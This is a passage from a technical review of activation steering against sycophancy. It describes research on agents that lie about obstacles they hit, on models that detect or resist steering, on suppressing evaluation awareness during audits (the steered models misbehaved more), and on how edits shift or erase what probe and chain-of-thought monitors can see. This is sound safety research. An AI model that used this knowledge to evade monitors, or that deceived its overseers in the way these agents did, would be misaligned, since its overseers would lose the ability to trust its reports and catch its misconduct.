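If side effects can't be predicted well, a developer might still reduce them by changing how steering moves the activation. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat this as an optimization problem. Let h be the current activation and d the direction to steer toward, both scaled to length one. Their method, COAST, looks for a new activation x that also has length one, has a chosen cosine α with d, and otherwise minimizes

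(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h).

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. It penalizes changes more along directions in which activations are usually large, on the assumption that the model relies on those directions more. If changes in every direction were penalized equally, the best x would lie on the shortest arc from h toward d, and the method would reduce to a standard rotation called Slerp.

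Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests, where success is easy to count. When ordinary vector addition succeeded 30% to 40% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the model's benchmark performance by 10% to 20%. At the same success rate, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with ordinary addition.

Slerp did almost as well as COAST. Its average benchmark accuracy was within 0.33 points of COAST's in every model. COAST's steering success rate was higher in three models, by at most 2.1 points, and lower in the fourth. Most of the improvement over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which both methods do, rather than from weighting the directions.

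It is also unclear how much this would help with sycophancy. Llama and Qwen passed similar accuracy tests after pruning, even though their response to reliable sources had weakened. The method allows any weighting, so a developer could choose a different Σ that penalizes changes to whatever supports useful updating. But the developer would first have to find features that serve updating and not sycophancy.

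### Whether finer edits are more specific

The steering experiments may have been too coarse to separate sycophantic agreement from factual agreement. A distinction that is clear in a few attention heads could blur once their outputs are added to the residual stream. Buchan suggests testing this by steering individual heads. If blurring is the problem, this should reduce sycophantic agreement and leave factual agreement unchanged. If the distinction only emerges as the model generates one word after another, steering heads at a single layer should also fail to separate the two.

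Several results favor more targeted edits. Chen and colleagues found that ablating a single opinion head in Llama corrected many more answers than it spoiled, and Genadi and colleagues traced a usable signal to a small set of middle-layer heads. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses a probe to identify the neurons most closely tied to sycophancy, then fine-tunes only their weights. The paper cites earlier work in which tuning a few selected modules reduced sycophancy more than tuning the whole model and preserved general capabilities.

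These studies support the claim that a small edit can spare a model's general abilities, but such an edit may still impair useful updating. In the pruning experiment, removing only 1,000 weights out of billions weakened the model's response to reliable sources. An opinion head that carries the user's preferred answer might also carry an expert's answer. Repeating the opinion-head ablation with claims from experts would test this.

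*THESIS-MoE* compares two edits that act only at the token where the model chooses its answer. One subtracts a fixed amount of a sycophancy direction, and the other subtracts an amount that depends on what the activation encodes about the user's belief. Because neither edit is active in plain text, one of the safety checks, which measures how well the model predicts plain text, can't reveal any harm from them. The results apply only to the choice of an answer, and open-ended replies still need to be tested.

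*Room to Reconsider* (2026) points to a limit on conditional edits. Ideally, an edit would make a model resist a challenge only when its first answer was right, but this depends on how well the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper also found that a sycophancy direction affects a model's ability to correct its own mistakes, and that the size of this effect depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers. Shapira and colleagues' models had to reply with a single letter, so an edit's side effects could be different in a model that reasons first.

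*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) addresses the trade-off most directly. Its method adjusts the model's attention to try to weaken the influence of unsupported pressure and strengthen that of evidence. Its benchmark presents each question in four forms: alone, with pressure from the user, with relevant information, and with both. A model is sycophantic if it adopts the user's unsupported answer, and stubborn if it keeps its original answer when the context supports another.

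Such a test would detect an edit that merely makes a model less responsive to contradiction. But the benchmark uses only questions that the model initially answers correctly, and it contradicts those answers with invented information. It therefore measures whether a model follows its context, but doesn't test cases where a reliable source corrects a real mistake, which Shapira and colleagues found were badly affected in Llama.

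### Models that resist or notice steering

A model sometimes partly undoes an edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated ones. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began a lesson on probability by discussing body positions, said it had made a mistake, and started again with a much better explanation. It recovered this way in 3.8% of steered replies, while the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. No model restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering.

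The model doesn't seem to need to detect the steering vector to correct itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic opening to an unsteered copy, it corrected itself even more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases, although it had only the text. It is harder to explain how the steered model stayed on topic afterward, because the steering continued throughout. Recent on-topic text accounted for only about half of the improvement. Adding an instruction to stop and return to the subject raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

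The researchers warn that the same tendency could interfere with beneficial steering, since the model doesn't distinguish helpful interventions from harmful ones. The risk is probably smaller for edits against sycophancy than these figures suggest, because a reply that disagrees with the user is still on topic and so is less likely to make the model start again.

Models can also learn to detect the vector itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report whether someone had injected a concept into their activations. The best detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training and raised no false alarms. Before this training, no model detected more than 8.1%. The skill was narrow, and Gemma 2 9B missed nearly all vectors with very different directions from those in its training.

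Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. In five models tested on factual questions, steering produced the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training than before. This is partly because strong steering had made some of the original models produce gibberish, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

### Steering a model only during an audit

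A laboratory can also edit a model for testing without intending to release the edited version. Before releasing a model, Anthropic has temporarily steered it to weaken its internal signs of recognizing a test, to see whether it behaves worse when it doesn't recognize one. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such experiments in scenarios designed to tempt the model to misbehave and in longer simulated conversations.

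*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during post-training. Steering made the model mention evaluations less often and sometimes made misaligned responses more common. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* puts the increase at 0% to 8%. Anthropic's steered tests of Claude Opus 4.6 included evaluations of deception and sycophancy.

The effect seems to vary with the kind of misbehavior. *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes the corresponding tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested made it more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with this steering, it misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

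Because the edit is temporary, its side effects can't harm users, but they can mislead the auditors. A rise in bad behavior might show how the model acts when it believes a situation is real, or the vector might have directly weakened refusal or some other safeguard. Comparing the result with random steering is only a partial check, because random vectors hardly changed any behavior in Ong and colleagues' study. Vectors for meaningful but unrelated concepts, applied at a similar strength, would be a stricter comparison.

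Steering awareness would also complicate these audits, which are meant to remove clues that a model is being tested. A model that can detect steering could treat the vector itself as such a clue.

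## Measurements of why the best direction for reading is not the best for steering

The direction that detects a behavior best is not always the one that changes it best, but developers often reuse a probe's direction as a steering vector, assuming the same direction works best for both. A small example shows how the two can differ.

### Two directions from the same examples

Suppose activations have only two entries, h = (h₁, h₂), and the mean difference Δμ = (δ₁, δ₂) points from sycophantic replies to truthful ones. Within each class, h₁ and h₂ vary because the replies differ in topic, length and wording. The two entries vary independently, with variances σ₁² and σ₂².

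A linear probe with weights w = (w₁, w₂) gives the two classes average scores that differ by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂,

and its scores within a class have a variance of

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂².

The best probe makes the gap as large as possible for a given variance. To find it, let u₁ = w₁σ₁ and u₂ = w₂σ₂. The variance is then u₁² + u₂², the squared length of u, and the gap is u₁(δ₁/σ₁) + u₂(δ₂/σ₂). For a fixed length, the gap is largest when u points along (δ₁/σ₁, δ₂/σ₂). Converting back to w gives weights proportional to

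(δ₁/σ₁², δ₂/σ₂²).

The probe therefore gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for other reasons. For longer activations whose entries vary together, the same argument leads to weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix and Δμ is the difference between the class means.

Now let Δμ = (4, 2), with variances of 16 and 1. The best probe is (4/16, 2/1) = (0.25, 2), or (1, 8) after rescaling. The average scores differ by 20 whether we use (1, 8) as the probe (1·4 + 8·2) or Δμ itself (4·4 + 2·2). But the standard deviation is √(16 + 64) ≈ 8.9 along (1, 8) and √(16·16 + 4·1) ≈ 16.1 along Δμ. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.94 along (1, 8) and 0.81 along Δμ.

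Steering adds one of these vectors to an activation. Suppose the average sycophantic activation is (0, 0), so the average truthful one is (4, 2). Adding Δμ to the sycophantic average gives the truthful average. Adding a vector of the same length along (1, 8) gives about (0.6, 4.4). The first entry hardly changes, and the second is more than two standard deviations beyond the truthful average. If later layers respond only to movement along Δμ, adding this vector has 55% of the effect of adding Δμ.

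That last assumption may be false. If later layers used only the second entry, the probe's direction would steer better than the mean difference Δμ. The derivation explains why the best probe's direction differs from Δμ, but finding out which one steers better requires an experiment.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker ran that experiment in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared a whole family of directions between the two ends, proportional to

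(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to every variance. In the example above, λ = 0 gives (1, 8), λ = 14 gives (1, 1), and a very large λ gives almost exactly the direction of Δμ. In these models λ has to be above zero, because the activations have more entries than there were examples, which leaves Σ without an inverse.

A longer vector generally has a stronger effect, so a fair comparison has to hold something else fixed. Sadeghi and Becker fixed the side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. For each sentence they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over all tokens of

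p₀ · log(p₀ / p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are a token's probabilities without and with steering. It is zero if steering changes nothing. Their budgets averaged between 0.0013 and 0.0028 per sentence, roughly the change from a 50–50 choice between two words to 53–47. They then compared the directions at the strengths that used up this budget.

The tests covered two concepts, truthfulness (true and false answers to questions) and sentiment (positive and negative reviews). In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best with a strong covariance adjustment, which gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best direction for reading shifted the model's preference toward true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

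Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model, and the order held in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and depth. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The combinations come from only three models and two concepts, so they are not independent confirmations. The researchers measured changes in the model's preferences, which may be too small to change its answer.

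Probes also transferred between models better than steering vectors. The researchers used linear maps fitted on neutral text to move directions from each model into the others. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred steering vectors, which were mean differences, kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, less than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC has a ceiling, which makes the probes look better. On a scale without one, the steering vectors kept less than the probes in 9 of 12 comparisons.

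### Letting a probe decide when to steer

A system could combine the two directions by using a probe to choose which questions to steer on and the mean difference as the steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on 4,000 trivia questions that the models could answer with "I don't know". The steering vector pointed toward questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts.

Steering the models on every question mainly affected uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers that the model repeated in at most two of five further samples. It turned 18% to 44% of these into "I don't know", depending on the model, but only 2% to 5% of the errors repeated in at least four samples. It also made the models withhold some correct answers.

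The gated version steered a question only if its probe score was higher than about 90% of the scores for correctly answered questions. The researchers decided in advance that gating would pass if it kept at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors while losing no more than half as many correct answers as ungated steering.

| Model | Uncertain errors withheld: all steered | Uncertain errors withheld: gated | Correct answers withheld: all steered | Correct answers withheld: gated | Passed? |
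|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44.4% | 28.9% | 7.5% | 2.5% | No |
| Qwen | 30.1% | 25.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% | Yes |
| Gemma | 18.3% | 17.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% | No |

In Llama, the gate protected correct answers but missed too many errors. In Gemma, steering every question made only 5 of 644 correct answers wrong, and gated steering made 4 wrong, so a gate could prevent little damage. A gate based on the model's uncertainty about its first word, which needs no probe, passed in Llama but failed in the other two models.

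The pass mark may be too strict a summary of the results. The researchers also compared the gate with weaker steering applied to every question, with the strength set so that both methods lost the same number of correct answers. In all three models, the gate withheld a larger share of the uncertain errors, by 2 to 13 percentage points.

Neither version did much to produce correct answers. Among errors where the model had found the right answer in at least one sample, steering corrected 3% to 11%, about as many as a random vector did (6% to 9%).

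### Choosing where to steer

High probe accuracy can also mislead researchers about which part of the network to edit. Genadi and colleagues trained probes to detect when a model abandons a correct answer after the user doubts it. In Gemma 3 4B, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate. The researchers then steered along the probes' directions in different parts of the network. The table shows how often the models still abandoned a correct answer.

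| Steering | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering the residual stream had almost no effect in Gemma, and in Llama it helped no more than randomly disturbing the attention heads. Steering a few middle-layer heads worked better in both models, although the benefit was often smaller on other question sets. On one set of science questions, the rate in Gemma fell only from 52.4% to 51.5%.

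The steered replies could still sound deferential. In one example, Gemma apologized and told the user they were right to question it, then gave the correct answer anyway.

Genadi and colleagues used probe directions at every location and did not try mean differences. Given Sadeghi and Becker's results, a mean difference might have worked better in the residual stream. The experiment therefore shows that the direction from an accurate residual-stream probe did not steer well, but it does not show that the residual stream is the wrong place to steer.

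The best layer for reading can also differ from the best layer for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, detected sycophancy best at layer 19 of 32, but steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10. The gap was similar for recognizing high-stakes situations, but for deception the best layers coincided. For Jain and colleagues' sycophantic styles, the best layer for steering came after the best layer for reading. A developer therefore can't find the right layer to edit by moving a fixed distance from the best layer for reading.

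Their comparison of directions also gave mixed results. For deception and high stakes, a trained probe detected the behavior best on new kinds of text, and the mean difference steered best, at least by its effect on the model's own judgments. For sycophancy, however, a mean difference taken at the last token detected the behavior best, with an AUROC of 0.88, and a probe that had learned which tokens to weight gave the best steering vector.

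The data may explain this reversal. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last word, so averaging over all tokens probably diluted the mean difference used for steering. Bajwa and Poesio did not try steering with the mean difference from the last token alone.

The result also depended on the measure of success. One measure was the steered model's answer when asked whether a transcript showed the behavior. The other was a second model's rating, from 1 to 10, of the steered model's own replies. On real conversations, steering toward "high stakes" shifted the steered model's judgment by more than the full difference between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts, but the rating of the steered model's replies rose only from 1.7 to 2.4.

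For sycophancy on arithmetic questions, steering with the mean difference at one strength raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4, but it moved the model's judgment in the wrong direction and made the replies much less coherent. A steering vector can therefore change what a model reports about a conversation without changing how it behaves, or the reverse. These experiments tested only how to induce the behaviors, so they don't show which direction would best suppress sycophancy.

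### Predicting errors without correcting them

If a model's activations reveal that its answer will be wrong, pushing them toward the values that accompany right answers might correct it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions. Liu focused on errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on questions it usually answered correctly, and trained a probe to distinguish these from its other errors.

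Liu then tested 29 steering configurations, with different directions, layers and strengths, on up to 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy, although the vectors were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined more closely. Removing the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu suggests that the error direction overlaps with computation the model needs to answer correctly, so any steering along it also disturbs that computation.

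The probe was weak. It was right 71.6% of the time, while always choosing the more common label would have been right 66.7% of the time, so steering along its direction may have failed just because the signal was poor. But a stronger probe, which separated these errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy, didn't lead to a reliable improvement either. A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the failure may be specific to adding or removing fixed directions.

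The same activations still helped decide which answers to trust. When the system withheld the 40% of answers that a correctness probe scored lowest, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, an improvement of 5.5 points.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a similar gap between reading and steering in a model that passes each token through its layers four times. A probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles to predict whether its eventual answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.76. Kirin chose steering directions in seven ways, but none consistently improved the answers. These steering tests were small, and one had only 12 held-out tasks.

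A probe can be perfectly accurate even if steering along its direction doesn't work reliably. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth without error, but small pushes along its direction had no consistent effect on how often the model told the truth. The model never told the truth in that test before steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase.

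High probe accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that steering along the probe's direction, or at its layer, will work. Buchan similarly found that sycophantic and factual agreement were separable but not separately steerable.

### Steering with directions that read poorly

A vector that steers well can also be a poor probe. In Gemma 3 12B, adding the mean-difference vector for either truthfulness or sentiment changed the model's behavior, but as probes the two vectors had AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.63, respectively. Someone who chose such a vector as a monitor because it steered well would get flags only a little better than guesses.

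In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks in each of six models. A function vector is the mean difference in activations between prompts that contain worked examples of a task and prompts that don't. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task, such as giving a word's opposite, without any examples in the prompt. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens couldn't find the correct answer at any layer. In only three, the logit lens found the answer but steering failed.

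These counts depend on a low threshold, since Nadaf required only 10% accuracy for either method to count as successful. The logit lens can also miss information that a trained probe would find. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, but no method Nadaf tried could read it in the other five.

The vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, before the answer became readable at around layers 28 to 32. They probably steer by changing which computation the later layers perform rather than by writing the answer into the residual stream. Success with this kind of edit isn't evidence that the same vector or layer would work well for monitoring.

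*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that, across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, steering with a mean difference worked better where the concept's representation was aligned with the words the model could output. Where a concept was present but not aligned, steering had no effect. But some of Nadaf's function vectors steered with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens translated them into incoherent lists of words. Alignment may matter for vectors that raise the score of particular words but not for those that trigger a longer computation.

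### Where reading and steering coincide

The two directions are identical when activations vary equally in every direction within each class. The covariance adjustment then doesn't change the direction of the mean difference, Δμ, so Δμ is also the best probe. More generally, the two directions are identical whenever multiplying Δμ by the covariance matrix changes only its length.

In real models, the best probe sometimes steers about as well as the mean difference. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment, the best sentiment probe had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's effect. Part of this agreement came from using different texts for reading and steering. With the same texts for both, a direction near the probe end of the family had only 22% to 54% of the effect, compared with 76% to 100% with different texts. For "unknown", the best probe steered 73% to 100% as strongly as the mean difference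 on uncertain errors.

Probe accuracy can also help narrow down where to edit. Genadi and colleagues chose attention heads by how accurately probes could read them, then steered each head along its own probe's direction. This was the most effective of their edits, so the best directions for reading and steering partly coincided within those heads, even though they differed in the residual stream.

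The relationship between reading and steering may also change during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured how well probes could read associations stated in the prompt at successive stages of training. In the Pythia models, probe accuracy rose, and at two model sizes the benefit of steering guided by the probes grew from almost nothing. The researchers could not tell whether the probes had become more useful for steering or the models had become easier to steer.

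## What an edit does to a monitor on the same model

A developer may want to edit and monitor the same model, for example by steering it away from deception and using a probe to detect any that remains. The edit changes the activations the probe reads. When both are applied at the same layer, the developer can calculate the edit's effect on the probe's scores with simple algebra.

### Steering shifts the scores and removal erases them

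Steering replaces h with h + αv, so a linear probe's score s = w·h + b becomes

w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v).

The added term doesn't depend on h, so every score shifts by the same amount. The ranking of the replies and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen before the edit is now off by that amount.

Suppose honest replies score −1 on average and deceptive ones +1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 0. The average deceptive reply is two standard deviations above the threshold, so recall is 97.7%. If steering lowers every score by 1.5, the average deceptive reply is one standard deviation below the threshold, and recall falls to 15.9%.

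| Edit and threshold | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, threshold 0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Scores lowered by 1.5, threshold 0 | 15.9% | almost 0% | 0.998 |
| Scores lowered by 1.5, threshold −1.5 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Scores raised by 1.5, threshold 0 | almost 100% | 84.1% | 0.998 |
| Probe's direction removed | all or none flagged | all or none flagged | 0.5 |

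A shift of this size isn't extreme. Steering by the full mean difference Δμ moves every score by w·Δμ, the gap between the two classes' average scores, which is 2 in this example. Steering along the probe's weights, as Genadi and colleagues did, produces the largest shift for a vector of a given length. If w and v are perpendicular, the probe's scores at that layer don't change.

Removing a direction u does more damage. A probe that reads along u then gives every reply the same score, b, so no threshold can separate the replies. The effect on other probes depends on which direction the developer removes. In the earlier two-entry example, the mean difference was (4, 2) and the best probe, (1, 8), had an AUROC of 0.94. Removing the mean-difference direction makes the two class averages identical, so even a refit linear probe does no better than chance. Removing the direction (1, 8) disables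 the original probe, but the averages still differ, and a refit probe would reach an AUROC of 0.75.

Silencing an attention head has a similar effect on a monitor that reads only that head, because the monitor then receives the same input for every reply. A monitor on the residual stream loses only that head's contribution. The effect of pruning has no equally simple formula, because how pruning changes the activations depends on the model's input.

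### Fewer alarms without a matching fall in deception

A misplaced threshold matters only if some deception persists after steering, as it did in two recent studies of AI agents. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file, which the agent could report or cover up. Steering made 56% of the selected deceptive runs honest, and the rest stayed deceptive. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), steering toward honesty cut the rate of false reports from 77% to 52% over 196 new episodes. It turned 47 lies into other reports but also produced 11 new lies.

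Suppose the edit in the worked example also makes 56% of deceptive replies honest. Before the edit, the monitor would flag 977 of 1,000 deceptive replies. Afterward, 440 would still be deceptive, and the monitor would flag about 70 of them. Alarms would fall by 93% but deception by only 56%, so a developer who judged the edit by the number of alarms would greatly overestimate its success.

A developer could reset the threshold by repeating Cooney and colleagues' calibration on ordinary chat with steering on. Precision would still fall, because deception is rarer after the edit. If 100 of 10,000 replies were deceptive before the edit and 44 are afterward, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 30% to 16% at the same recall and false positive rate.

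Jain and colleagues measured how much such a correction can recover, although a prompt, not an edit, caused the shift they studied. They trained a probe to identify three sycophantic styles when a system prompt described the model's character, then tested it on situations without that prompt. The prompt had shifted all the activations by a roughly constant offset. At layer 22, the probe's accuracy was 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. It rose to 82% after the researchers rescaled each set of activations to mean zero and variance one. A new probe trained without the system prompt reached 100%, so the offset explained much, but not all, of the loss.

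Recentering the scores also assumes that the share of deceptive replies stays the same, but the edit is meant to change it. If half of a test set was deceptive before steering and a quarter is afterward, the average score in the worked example falls by 2, not 1.5. Lowering the threshold by 2 would flag 15.9% of honest replies. The error is negligible in ordinary traffic, where deception is rare both before and after the edit.

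### Edits that change the ranking

The ranking of replies is sure to stay the same only if steering adds the same vector every time. Some methods scale the vector by the length of the activation, so the shift becomes α‖h‖(w·v). For example, a deceptive reply might have a score of 1 and an activation of length 20, while an honest reply has a score of −0.5 and an activation of length 10. If the shift is −0.2 times the length, the scores become −3 and −2.5, and the honest reply now looks more suspicious. Methods that rotate activations to keep their length fixed can also reorder replies.

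Selective steering also changes the ranking. Li, Guo and colleagues used a detector to read the agent's activations before the agent committed to an honest or deceptive outcome, and steered only the runs the detector flagged. Suppose that, in the worked example, a system lowers the scores of only the replies that start above 0, and the same probe then rescores every reply. Most deceptive replies would drop to around −0.5, while most honest ones would stay near −1. The AUROC would fall from 0.998 to about 0.80.

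The detector's original score doesn't have this problem, because it is taken before the edit. A developer should therefore keep that score as a record of which runs were suspicious, but would need another check to find out which of those runs the steering corrected.

### Where to place the monitor

An edit at layer 20 doesn't change what the first 19 layers compute from a given text, so it doesn't directly shift the activations that a monitor in those layers reads. But the edit changes which words the model writes, and each new word becomes input for the next step. The monitor's input therefore comes from different text as the reply goes on, and its error rates may change for that reason alone.

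A monitor that reads early layers can also be less accurate. In Qwen3-30B, Vennemeyer and colleagues could distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, but above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Steering began to work at around layer 20, so a monitor placed well before the edit would read a much weaker signal. For Jain and colleagues' sycophantic styles, the best layer for reading came before the best layers for editing, so a monitor could be placed before the edit. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on sycophancy, the order was reversed, so the monitor would come after the edit.

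A developer could also separate the edit and the monitor in time, by steering the model while it writes its reasoning, then switching the edit off and reading activations while it writes its report. In *The Agent Knew*, steering only the agent's written reasoning reduced false reports about as much as steering both the reasoning and the report. Some influence would remain, because attention heads copy information from the steered reasoning into later positions. In that study, steering along the directions that best detected lies did not reduce lying, so an effective edit and an accurate monitor would use different directions. How much the edit shifts the monitor's readings would then depend on how much those directions overlap.

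A developer could also have an unedited copy of the model process the finished conversation and run the monitor on that copy. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe would suit this, since its question comes after the reply. This requires an additional pass through the model, and the copy might represent the edited model's lie differently from one of its own.

If the monitor has to come after the edit, the developer should calibrate it with the edit active. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) makes a similar point about steering at several layers, where each intervention changes what the next layer receives.

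### What other probes recover after a removal

Research on concept erasure tests how thoroughly an edit can remove an attribute, such as gender, from activations, usually while keeping what the model needs for another task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains that LEACE, a 2023 method, guarantees that no linear predictor of the erased attribute can do better than a constant guess. Removing the exact mean difference also achieves this, because it makes the class averages equal, but LEACE changes the activations least on average. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a steering direction is the same as LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction.

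The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes. Suppose that, along some direction, honest replies all score 0, while half of the deceptive ones score 2 and half score −2. Both classes average 0, so a linear probe trained on these scores does no better than chance, but a probe that uses the absolute value separates them perfectly. Information can also remain within particular topics. *Operational Abstractions* fitted a separate linear probe for each class of the main task, and these recovered a concept that a single overall probe could not. Separate monitors for medical and financial questions might therefore still work after an overall monitor has failed.

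Nonlinear erasure has improved. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) could hide a concept from one kind of nonlinear predictor but not from others. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions. By October 2026, the method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) had held up against three other families of probe on a set of biographies. The probes predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common one, but they still predicted profession with 73% to 75% accuracy. On another dataset, probes beat the same kind of baseline by about 7 points on the erased attribute. If such a method worked equally well on deception, replacing the monitor at the edited layer would help little.

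An edit can also change behavior without removing the information a monitor needs. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined seven methods of making image classifiers forget a class. Several stopped the classifier from ever naming that class correctly, but a linear probe could still recover the class from the activations.

Vennemeyer and colleagues removed directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise from the activations of Qwen3-30B. For each behavior, they combined mean differences from nine datasets and projected out the resulting directions. Removing the directions for sycophantic agreement lowered its AUROC to between 0.44 and 0.55, about chance, as expected from the algebra. Removing the praise directions did not change that AUROC, and removing the genuine agreement directions lowered it only in the early layers. An edit that removes sycophantic praise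 could therefore leave a monitor for sycophantic agreement intact. The researchers scored the activations at the layer they had edited, so they didn't test whether later layers restore the signal.

Ten directions did not contain all the information about the sycophantic styles. After removing them, Jain and colleagues trained a new probe, which correctly identified 29% to 41% of examples of each style at layer 18, where guessing among the four classes would give 25%. Repeating the test at layer 34 gave 37% to 60%.

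### Whether later layers rebuild the signal

Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another often made up for part of its contribution to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Ablating many of the heads in later layers had a smaller effect than their direct contributions would suggest, because the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss.

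More recent evidence is less direct. *MoRFI* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B to recover knowledge it had lost in fine-tuning. The steering vectors were about two to four times as long as the change fine-tuning had made to the average activation, but the extra length did not seem to impair recovery. The paper describes this result as consistent with repair in later layers and leaves direct measurement to future work.

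Jain and colleagues report that some heads compensate for each other. They base this on pairs of heads whose joint ablation changed the output by only 16% to 28% as much as the two separate ablations added together. But if either head could replace the other, removing one should do little and removing both should do much more. Their test on ten heads fits compensation better, because for the flattering style, removing all ten together had 1.48 times the effect of the separate removals added together.

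These studies measured the model's output, but a monitor depends on a particular internal signal. Later layers might restore the answer through a different mechanism without restoring activity along the probe's direction, or they might restore that activity while the answer stays changed. A developer therefore can't infer from a restored answer that a downstream monitor works again.

A steered model can also recover partway through a reply. McKenzie and colleagues found that steered models sometimes stop and start again, but they counted only explicit restarts, so their figures would leave out recoveries without one. A monitor that averages its scores over a whole reply would combine scores for activations from before and after the recovery.

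### Steering and what a model discloses in its reasoning

Steering can also affect monitors that read the model's written reasoning instead of its activations. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-8B. The model had to choose a software library for a coding task, and the prompt mentioned a nontechnical concern about its usual choice, such as how the project treated its contributors. When the model switched libraries, another language model checked whether the written reasoning showed that concern's influence.

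Without steering, the reasoning disclosed the influence in 18 of 20 switches (90%). Steering toward "rationalizing", or justifying decisions on technical grounds, reduced this to 12 of 19 (63%). The evidence for an effect is weak, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen, and this was the largest drop among six steering vectors. A vector for sycophancy hardly changed the rate, with disclosure in 14 of 16 switches (88%).

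The effect did not appear in everyday choices between two options, such as which flight to book, where the same "rationalizing" vector changed disclosure from 34% to 38%. In a third setting, the model disclosed the influence only 5% of the time without steering, so disclosure could hardly drop. In the coding task, adding a system prompt to the steering brought disclosure back to between 92% and 100%, even though the prompts included instructions to set nontechnical concerns aside. The vectors were meant to make reasoning less open, so the results are limited evidence about edits meant to make a model more honest. Still, they are a reason to recheck a text-based monitor after steering.

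### The missing experiment

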